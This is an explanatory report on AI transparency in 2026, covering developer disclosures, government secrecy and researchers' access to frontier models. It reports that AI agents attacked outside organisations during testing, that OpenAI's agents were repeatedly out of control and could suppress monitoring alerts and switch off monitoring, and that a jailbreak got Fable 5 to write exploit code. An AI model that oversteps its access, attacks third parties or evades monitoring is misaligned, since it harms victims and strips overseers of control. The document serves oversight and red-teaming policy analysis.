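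In their frameworks, most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. An official who reads such a framework can't predict what the company will do after a bad test result or check afterwards whether it kept its word. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

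The researchers think companies can avoid vagueness. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Fear of fines might explain some of the vague language, but for each of those stronger commitments, at least one company has already accepted the legal risk.

### What came out after the 2026 agent incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which reported the attack before OpenAI did. About a week later, on 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI volunteered this information, which Hugging Face might not have worked out on its own.

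*OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) relays a report that ten days passed between the attack and OpenAI's admission to the victim. OpenAI may not have been concealing what it knew for all of that time. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. In this account, OpenAI investigated odd behaviour by its agents, contacted Hugging Face about it, and only then learned that the agents had carried out the attack. If so, OpenAI could have detected the unexpected behaviour itself, as its technical report states, and still have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, as California emphasises.

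OpenAI then volunteered much more than the bare admission. Its talk and technical report described how agents began to misuse an internal system in May, two months before the attack, and caused an outage there in early July. The technical report also covered an attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. Outsiders were unlikely to discover these facts. The company also commissioned and published an independent report.

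Anthropic's disclosure was more clearly voluntary, because the incidents might never have become public without its own review. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three in which its models had broken into other organisations, the earliest in April. It published the result on 30 July. Two of the three victims told Anthropic that they hadn't noticed anything, and the company was still trying to reach the third (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

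The two disclosures fit the invented example fairly well. A victim had already noticed OpenAI's attack, and Anthropic came forward after a rival had. But two cases can't confirm the theory, and Anthropic may also have wanted to warn the victims or to look more careful than OpenAI.

Other information came out under pressure. California opened a formal investigation in August, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI probably wouldn't have given the office that number without the investigation. The state also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.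 It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

### Consequences for the two companies

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but the penalty could be far larger if the court counted every misled customer. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court order is probably the greater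 threat.

The case against OpenAI cites the company's own publications. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's report in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. He also cites OpenAI's research finding, published a month later, that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint uses OpenAI's long record of public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous.

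However, California didn't need OpenAI's candour to learn of the attack, and the state isn't suing the company for admitting it. Bonta's main accusations are that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled people about its precautions. He also objects to how little the company told investigators. OpenAI disputes this, and says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to. The suit therefore gives developers conflicting lessons, because both their admissions and their refusal to say more can become evidence.

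In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. Stanciuc relayed a Bloomberg report that any formal investigation could slip from December to January.

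The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing, so whether the Act applies is disputed. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Anthropic's case is the better test of whether governments punish candour, because the company searched its own records and reported incidents that two of the victims had missed. California's November suit named only OpenAI, perhaps because Anthropic found and reported its own incidents, or because those incidents seem to have been less serious. Anthropic's models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, while California alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack lasting about two and a half days. If the Commission fines Anthropic mainly for incidents the company found and reported itself, other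 companies will have a strong reason not to look for incidents of their own.

### Caution or bargaining?

Companies might exaggerate these legal dangers to avoid oversight. A government that depends on voluntary cooperation has to keep developers willing to talk, so a company can trade small amounts of information for lighter rules. Legal risk is also a more respectable reason for withholding information than not wanting to be regulated.

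OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face attack fits both explanations. It published a detailed account of an embarrassing failure, which would be odd if it simply wanted to keep regulators ignorant. But it decided what went into that account, and it allegedly disclosed much less when the attorney general chose the questions. A company might control its disclosures this way to limit its legal risk or to strengthen its position in negotiations.

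Developers may hold back information because they fear penalties or as a bargaining tactic. To help distinguish these motives, a government could promise not to use a certain kind of report in enforcement, then see whether companies send more of those reports. If they do, fear of penalties was probably a real obstacle. If companies raise a new objection each time officials remove an old one, they are more likely to be bargaining.

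The kind of information companies withhold would also help show why they withhold it. A company that fears lawsuits should hide facts that suggest it was at fault, but it has little reason to hide a general finding, such as that a common safety test is unreliable. A company that wants to prevent regulation might hide both. Timing could also help, because a company that fears lawsuits should share less when it is being sued, while one bargaining over regulation should share less when legislators are drafting a bill.

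Internal messages would be the most direct evidence of why developers hold back information, and California's lawsuit may produce some, since each side in a US civil case can demand relevant documents from the other. For now, fear of legal consequences seems to explain OpenAI's thin replies to an investigator who was preparing to sue it. It explains the vague safety frameworks less well, because companies could copy stronger promises that their competitors have already made. Those companies probably also want to keep their freedom to decide.

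## Why do independent researchers see so little of the evidence?

University and non-profit researchers know less about frontier models than either developers or governments do. They can use the same products as everyone else and read whatever companies and public bodies decide to publish, but they need permission to see anything more. Developers have the same reasons to be careful with researchers as with officials, and researchers have less to bargain with because they can't pass laws or impose fines. Governments also withhold information from them. In June 2026, the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it had tested.

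### What an ordinary account can't show

Researchers can do some important work with only an ordinary user account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outsiders found in released models. For example, safeguards could fail when the user wrote in a less common language, and researchers could remove them by training the model further through the developer's own service.

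Other questions need deeper access. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison. The model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the question before the model saw it. The user can't tell which, but the difference matters because someone who stole the model could run it without the filter. To find out, a researcher would need to test the model without the filter, and ideally also a version from before its safety training. The researcher would also need a copy that doesn't change, since developers can alter a product halfway through a study.

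| What researchers need | What it would let them do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test the public product | Look for ways around its safeguards | Terms of service |
| Deeper or earlier access to the model | Learn why it behaves as it does, in time to affect its release | The developer's discretion |
| The developer's internal data | See how often models fail in real use | Trade secrets, users' privacy and fear of lawsuits |
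| Computing power | Repeat tests often enough to trust the results | Cost |
| Freedom to publish | Let other people check the work | Non-disclosure agreements |

With "black-box" access, testers see only what goes into a model and what comes out. With "white-box" access, they can also examine its weights, its design and the calculations it makes as it produces an answer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders often get only black-box access, and they rarely get it more than a few weeks before a model's launch. Shallow or hurried tests are more likely to miss a danger. Such tests can be worse than none if the company cites the clean result as a reason to release the model.

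Internal data is even harder to get. Conversations with a chatbot are private, unlike public posts on a social network, which anyone can study, so only the developer can see how people use the chatbot and where it goes wrong. Similarly, no outsider could have searched the 141,000 test runs that Anthropic checked for break-ins.

Researchers who get early access usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It protects the company's secrets, but it may also give the company a say over whether and when the researchers publish. If a company allows good results to be published and delays bad ones, the public gets a flattering picture even though every published result is true. Readers may not even know whom to ask about missing results. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming the people who did them.

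Developers have some good reasons to limit access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that outside testers could leak secrets, though it describes this as unlikely, and that supporting them takes up staff time. It suggests borrowing precautions from other industries, such as dividing the work so that no tester sees everything. The EU's code of practice for developers says they should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't explain what that means. Until someone defines it, evaluators have to negotiate access with companies that can refuse.

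### Terms of service that forbid safety testing

In early 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies prohibited users from bypassing their models' safeguards. A researcher who checked whether a model would give instructions for a bomb therefore broke the same rule as someone who wanted to build one. The company could close the researcher's account without giving a reason, and this might also end other projects that depended on the account.

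Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". It also warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's copyright and this cost the company money, it would collect that money from them.

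US law adds to the risk. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue someone for using its computers without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. It isn't clear how either law applies to jailbreaking a model. But when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI accused the newspaper of hacking its model to gather evidence.

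Some researchers responded by choosing milder topics or sharing sensitive findings only with people they knew. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test on their own computers without risking the loss of an account. As a result, outsiders may learn most about the models that are easiest to obtain, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

It is hard to know how much research the terms prevented. Longpre et al. drew their account from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they point out that this leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. But they also say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

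### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test their models in good faith. The legal part would be a promise not to sue. The technical part would be a promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, and to restore any suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would avoid harming users or looking at private data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so that the company could fix the problem.

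The most important condition is who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for traditional security research, such as finding ways to break into accounts, but reserved the final decision on good faith for themselves. A company with that power could decide that a researcher had acted in bad faith whenever it disliked a result, so Longpre and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to justify their conduct in court.

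Criminals posing as researchers aren't a serious problem for legal protection, because a court can look at what someone did and refuse to protect anyone who broke the rules. Protecting accounts from suspension is harder, because a company that sees someone asking about nerve gas has to decide immediately whether to block them. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and non-profit groups vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, a role similar to the one the University of Michigan has played for research on Meta's social media data. They concede that companies might accept only friendly partners. Companies that won't share the decision could at least offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

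A company's promise not to sue researchers doesn't prevent prosecutors from charging them. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, and HackerOne, a security company, has pressed the department to explain how this applies to AI, according to CyberScoop. A safe harbour would also make it safer for researchers to test the public product, but it wouldn't give them access to internal data or unreleased models.

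After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre et al., 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. This should make adoption easier, but researchers get no protection from a developer that doesn't sign up.

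Better rules for reporting flaws would help even when nobody fears a lawsuit. In 2024, researchers disagreed about whether to warn a company before publishing, and some companies were much more likely than others to reply. The usual 90-day wait between warning a company and publishing also works less well for AI than for ordinary software. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed.

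### Who pays, and who leaves

Testing frontier models can be expensive. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company's network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). If tokens cost $10 per million, ten full-length attempts would cost $10,000, and running the same test on five models would cost $50,000.

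Some developers give researchers free or subsidised use of their models. This helps, but it lets each company choose who can afford to study its models. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI improved a researcher's chances of getting into its access programmes. Applicants without connections sometimes heard nothing.

Relying on a company's money can also affect what researchers say. AI100's *What should the roles of academia and industry be* (2021), part of a long-running Stanford study of AI, warned that a company can easily withdraw support from an ethics group whose findings conflict with its interests. A company rarely has to do this, because researchers who hope for another grant can work out which findings would be unwelcome.

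The same worry applies to commercial testing firms. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* that safety claims still rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they choose. UK AISI and CAISI also test models, so "entirely" is too strong, but the description fits most of the remaining evidence. The Federation wants an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers no longer choose their own.

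Public money is an alternative, though public funders can have conflicts of interest too. Matt Clifford, who chairs the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep his post at ARIA, which funds a lot of AI research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the minister for AI how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, but didn't allege that any had.

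Researchers also leave for industry. AI100 cited a count of 131 AI academics who moved to companies between 2004 and 2018, and another 90 who reduced their university roles to work for one. That is only about 15 people a year, but each might have trained many students. The study behind the count found that the departures harmed doctoral training. These figures predate ChatGPT, and industry is probably more attractive now, given what AI companies pay.

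A researcher who joins a developer can see the evidence but usually can't discuss it in public. Some researchers later return to work outside the companies. Paul Christiano led work at OpenAI on making models follow human intentions, then left in 2021 to found a non-profit research group and later became CAISI's head of AI safety.

### Slow papers and fast models

Academic publishing is too slow for most decisions about frontier models. Researchers normally submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in May, get decisions in September and present their work in December. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it on 8 July, according to CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so GLM-5.2 would have been superseded before an academic who started studying it in June had written the paper.

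Government deadlines can be just as short. Researchers who wanted to influence the framework for Executive Order 14409 had two months, and they couldn't see a draft.

AI researchers partly avoid the delay of peer review by posting papers online first. Officials can read the work immediately, but they have to judge its quality themselves, and few offices have the staff to do that.

Career incentives are harder to change. Universities mainly reward original publications. A regulator may need last year's test run on this year's model, but a journal may not consider that work new. Advising a parliamentary committee can take weeks and add little to an application for promotion.

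In the 1970s, Nathan Caplan and his colleagues interviewed 204 senior US federal officials about their use of social science. In a 1979 article, Caplan described researchers and policymakers as "two communities" with different values, rewards and languages. In this account, good research goes unused because the two groups don't understand each other or want the same things, so producing more of it won't help much.

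Later reviews broadly support the practical side of this. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (Oliver, Innvær and colleagues, 2014) covered 145 studies. The most common barriers were poor access to good, relevant research and research that arrived too late. Collaboration between researchers and policymakers was among the things that helped most often. But most of the studies concerned health policy, and many relied on people's opinions about what had helped or hindered. They don't show how much removing the barriers would improve decisions.

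Caplan's account explains the conflict over timing and rewards in AI quite well, but it leaves out the developers, who hold most of the evidence. Officials in the health studies had trouble obtaining existing research, whereas AI researchers often can't do the research at all because they don't have access to the model. Better relationships with officials wouldn't solve that unless the officials could also provide access. The communities in AI are also less separate than the ones Caplan described, since the same experts move between universities, companies and government institutes. A former OpenAI researcher at CAISI may understand an academic's questions but not be allowed to answer them.

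### The halt to CAISI's publications

CAISI could have filled some of the gap, because it tests models that academics can't access. In June 2026, however, the administration told it to pause its public reports while officials carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from The Wall Street Journal, which cited unnamed sources. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was still expected to test models and work with other agencies.

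CAISI has published some work since the halt, although ABC News reported in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". By 6 December, the new items on the news page of NIST, its parent agency, included assessments of three Chinese models, guidance on handling incidents, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, but no evaluation of an American model.

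Evaluations of American models were scarce even before the halt. The most recent pre-release test of an American model on NIST's list dates from before June 2025, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. The instruction therefore mostly stopped reports the public might have received, rather than ending a regular supply.

The joint report on Kimi K3 shows what readers now miss. It came out on 23 July, and its text compares the Chinese model with American ones only as a group:

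| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable comparison models, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in a 32-step simulated network attack | 17 | 28.5 (US models) |
| Software flaws, out of 41, that it could exploit to run its own code | 0 | 20 |

These figures are useful for judging how far China is behind, but a researcher can't use them to find out which American developer's model is the most dangerous or whether a new version is worse than the last.

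CAISI may also have left out some findings on Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study whether those models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited reports that CAISI had stopped including such findings. He asked why it had stopped and why officials had blocked its model assessments.

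The halt makes it harder to settle the dispute over CAISI's independence. Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told ABC News that CAISI officials had begun answering informally to a White House office. The administration's plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House makes their account more plausible. There is no public evidence that anyone has softened the centre's findings to please the industry, as critics fear, but if the findings stay secret, outsiders could not detect it.

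CAISI also seems to have become less visible in other ways. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing new, or it may have reported its findings without public credit. In May, before the halt, the Commerce Department also removed without explanation a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

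### A testing framework that outsiders can't read

The White House finished its AI testing framework at the beginning of August 2026 but didn't publish it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it also hadn't disclosed what the tests would measure or when companies would start using the framework. The tests are supposed to show whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

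The non-profit group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act that month, and sued four government bodies on 1 September to enforce its request. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group says it also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. It argues that the executive branch is now effectively choosing which companies can release their products. This may be an exaggeration, since the order describes the process as voluntary, but outsiders can't tell how voluntary it is in practice without seeing the framework.

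The two sides reached an agreement in September. But around the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Members of Congress had many of the same questions. On 26 June 2026, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. He supported a role for the National Security Agency in testing, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration what standards it used to restrict a model and which officials made the decision. They also asked whether independent experts could help design the tests,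 and under what legal authority. Senators still had to ask this two months after the order, which suggests that most researchers had little chance of finding out.

British legislators have had trouble too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Onwurah wrote to ask the government what incidents developers have to report and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Three days later, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to UK AISI's director that his committee had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting. The institute had then offered a date when Parliament wasn't sitting. This looks more like poor organisation than secrecy, and UK AISI publishes far more about American models than CAISI does. But the committee needed the meeting to finish an inquiry, and it got no evidence from the institute in the meantime.

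### Does national security justify the secrecy?

There is a serious case for keeping some test results secret. The instruction to CAISI came as officials grew more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Attackers might learn from a detailed report which model to use and how to get the most out of it. Even a bare result can help them if it shows that an approach they had dismissed works. Some tests also draw on secret intelligence, so publishing the questions could reveal what a government knows about its enemies.

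Critics reply that this justifies withholding details, but not whole reports or the rules of the process. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, said in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, for example, that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". A model could pass every test because the tests were too easy, and only the government and the participating companies would be able to notice.

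The critics have the better argument about the framework. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can see it, so the government can't be hiding it to stop them from preparing for the tests. The government could keep the test questions secret and still publish which dangers it tests for, who does the testing and what happens when a model fails.

The arguments for and against publishing CAISI's reports are more evenly balanced. A report on an unreleased American model could expose a company's secrets as well as help attackers, and UK AISI's publications don't prove that every American report would be safe to release. But fear of misuse is a poor explanation for what CAISI has published. CAISI and UK AISI published what Kimi K3 could do, even though its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks and its developer was about to let anyone download it. Attackers could use it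 more easily than a closely guarded American model. Competition with China may better explain the difference in treatment, and so may a struggle over responsibilities, since some officials thought the executive order had given CAISI's work to a new group.

### What government institutes could share with one another

Governments also have to decide what to tell their allies. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American institutes should give an international network of similar bodies. Most other members have no frontier developers in their own countries, so they depend heavily on these two institutes for information.

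Thurnherr suggests that the institutes ask whether a useful piece of information contains a company's secrets, and whether it could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security if it leaked. If the answer to both is no, they should share it. If either answer is yes, they should normally keep it from the network, though they might share it with a trusted ally. If the answer is unclear, they should decide case by case.

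| Tier | Examples |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Standards for testing and managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Early research, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed test methods, test results shared after a model's release |
| "High Trust": don't share with the network by default | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on developers |

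Detailed test methods are in the middle tier because they can be dangerous in themselves. To find out whether a model could help with an attack, testers have to get the best possible performance out of it, and anyone who obtained their instructions could do the same.

If institutes shared more, newer ones could avoid repeating work, and common standards would spare developers from conflicting demands. But a leak could make developers stop cooperating, and neither institute can force them to continue. Thurnherr also warns that institutes that share everything might all adopt the same methods and miss the same dangers.

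The two questions leave a lot to judgement, especially in the middle tier, and Thurnherr expects the categories to change. If governments gained the power to demand information, for example, they would need to worry less about keeping companies happy.

Thurnherr wrote the scheme for governments, but officials could use the same questions to decide what independent researchers may see. The top tier includes standards for which models to test and how to evaluate them. Most of it would be safe to publish, and publishing it would let academics criticise the tests even when they can't run them. The unpublished American framework presumably contains such standards, and by Thurnherr's test the government should at least be sharing them with its allies.

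## What did Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026 show?

The US government used national security powers against Anthropic twice in 2026. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic responded by switching off its two newest models for every customer. The company had been in regular contact with officials before both decisions, so a lack of conversation can't explain them.

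### How a jailbreak reached the White House

The June dispute grew out of Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic reportedly cut off a telecoms company's access soon after officials asked, but the longer list damaged trust. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic's next release.

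That release came on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and nobody had objected.

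Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak. It got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

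Amazon knew how to report the flaw to Anthropic, but it had no agreed way to report it to the government. A chance remark alerted the Treasury, which was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. With an agreed channel, Amazon could have sent its written report to Anthropic and CAISI at the same time. Instead, officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, the company complained in its 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

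### An ultimatum, and two accounts of it

The two sides disagree about how much they talked before the order. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which relays reporting by Politico and others, describes 24 hours of discussions among senior officials and the company. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

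According to Anthropic's side, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A source told Herrera and Nolan that there had been no earlier warning. Both sides' accounts could be partly true if officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models without explaining the danger or what they would do if it refused.

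Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, access to either model. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality quickly, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut out everyone. The order also affected the NSA, which was using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

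The administration objected to Anthropic's attitude as well as to the flaw. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness". In this account, Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the flaw or pausing access, but it dismissed the finding as isolated.

Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow and that models long on the market could do the same things. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, reports its tests of this claim. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. Anthropic ran the tests itself and gave Moussouris Amazon's report, so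 this isn't neutral evidence, but anyone else with the report could repeat the tests.

Anthropic probably has the stronger argument about what the jailbreak had produced, but officials may have been more worried about what it could lead to. One told Axios that they didn't see other models as national security threats, because those models didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. If so, a small hole in Fable's safeguards could matter more than a large one in a weaker model's, because it could give access to greater capabilities. Comparing the two models' outputs doesn't address that worry. Anthropic's other main point partly addresses it, which is that thousands of hours of testing had not turned up a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

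### No severity scale and no referee

Developers and governments had no shared way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria, and the last column here is a rough attempt to apply them to Amazon's finding:

| Criterion | A jailbreak scores high if... | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | it takes attackers far beyond existing tools | Low, if Anthropic's tests are right |
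| Breadth | it works for many kinds of attack | Apparently low |
| Ease of weaponisation | turning it into an attack takes little effort | Unclear: the technique was simple, but so were the flaws it found |
| Discoverability | other people can easily obtain the technique | Possibly high, because it was simple |

Anthropic stressed that the technique was simple, which may count against the company on discoverability. The scale therefore wouldn't have settled the argument, but it would have directed attention to whether weaker models could do the same, which testers could check quickly. Anthropic had already made a version of that comparison by the evening of 12 June.

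A weakness of the scale is that it measures capability gain against tools that are already available, including other AI models. As the industry releases more capable models, the same jailbreak will score lower, even if the danger to the public has grown. Companies have an interest in a standard like that, which is a reason for governments to help write it.

CAISI was the obvious body to judge the dispute, even though its director had changed abruptly in April. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer left open whether CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before Lutnick signed the letter.

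Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the original safeguards, the technical case for an emergency order was weak. But CAISI hasn't published its own assessment, so this relies on the account of the company whose safeguards it tested.

Other departments didn't formally review the decision either. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments examine the application. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, and Kessler said such letters don't require the same review. The Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to companies that export chip technology to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* called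 this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some members thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If other departments had reviewed the order, they might have caught these problems, and the NSA could have said that it was using the model.

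Officials seem to have had only two responses ready, a request for voluntary withdrawal and a worldwide licence requirement. They could have given Anthropic a few days to block the technique, or limited Fable to vetted users while CAISI tested it. Mayer Brown suggests the department could publish technical thresholds for models of concern, so developers would know in advance what worries the government.

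### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that no developer can meet this standard now, and that requiring it might be incompatible with useful frontier models.

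The government eventually accepted less than it had first demanded. On 26 June Lutnick let about 100 organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June his department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests from ordinary users.

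The company published four commitments, some of which continued work it was already doing:

- Give government testers expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- Tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- Provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
- Work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

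These would supply much of what was missing on 11 June, but they bind only Anthropic. The government's commitments are vaguer. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work together on "protocols and standards and releases" without elaborating, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He also reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. The published terms do not oblige officials to share their evidence or to consult CAISI before issuing another order.

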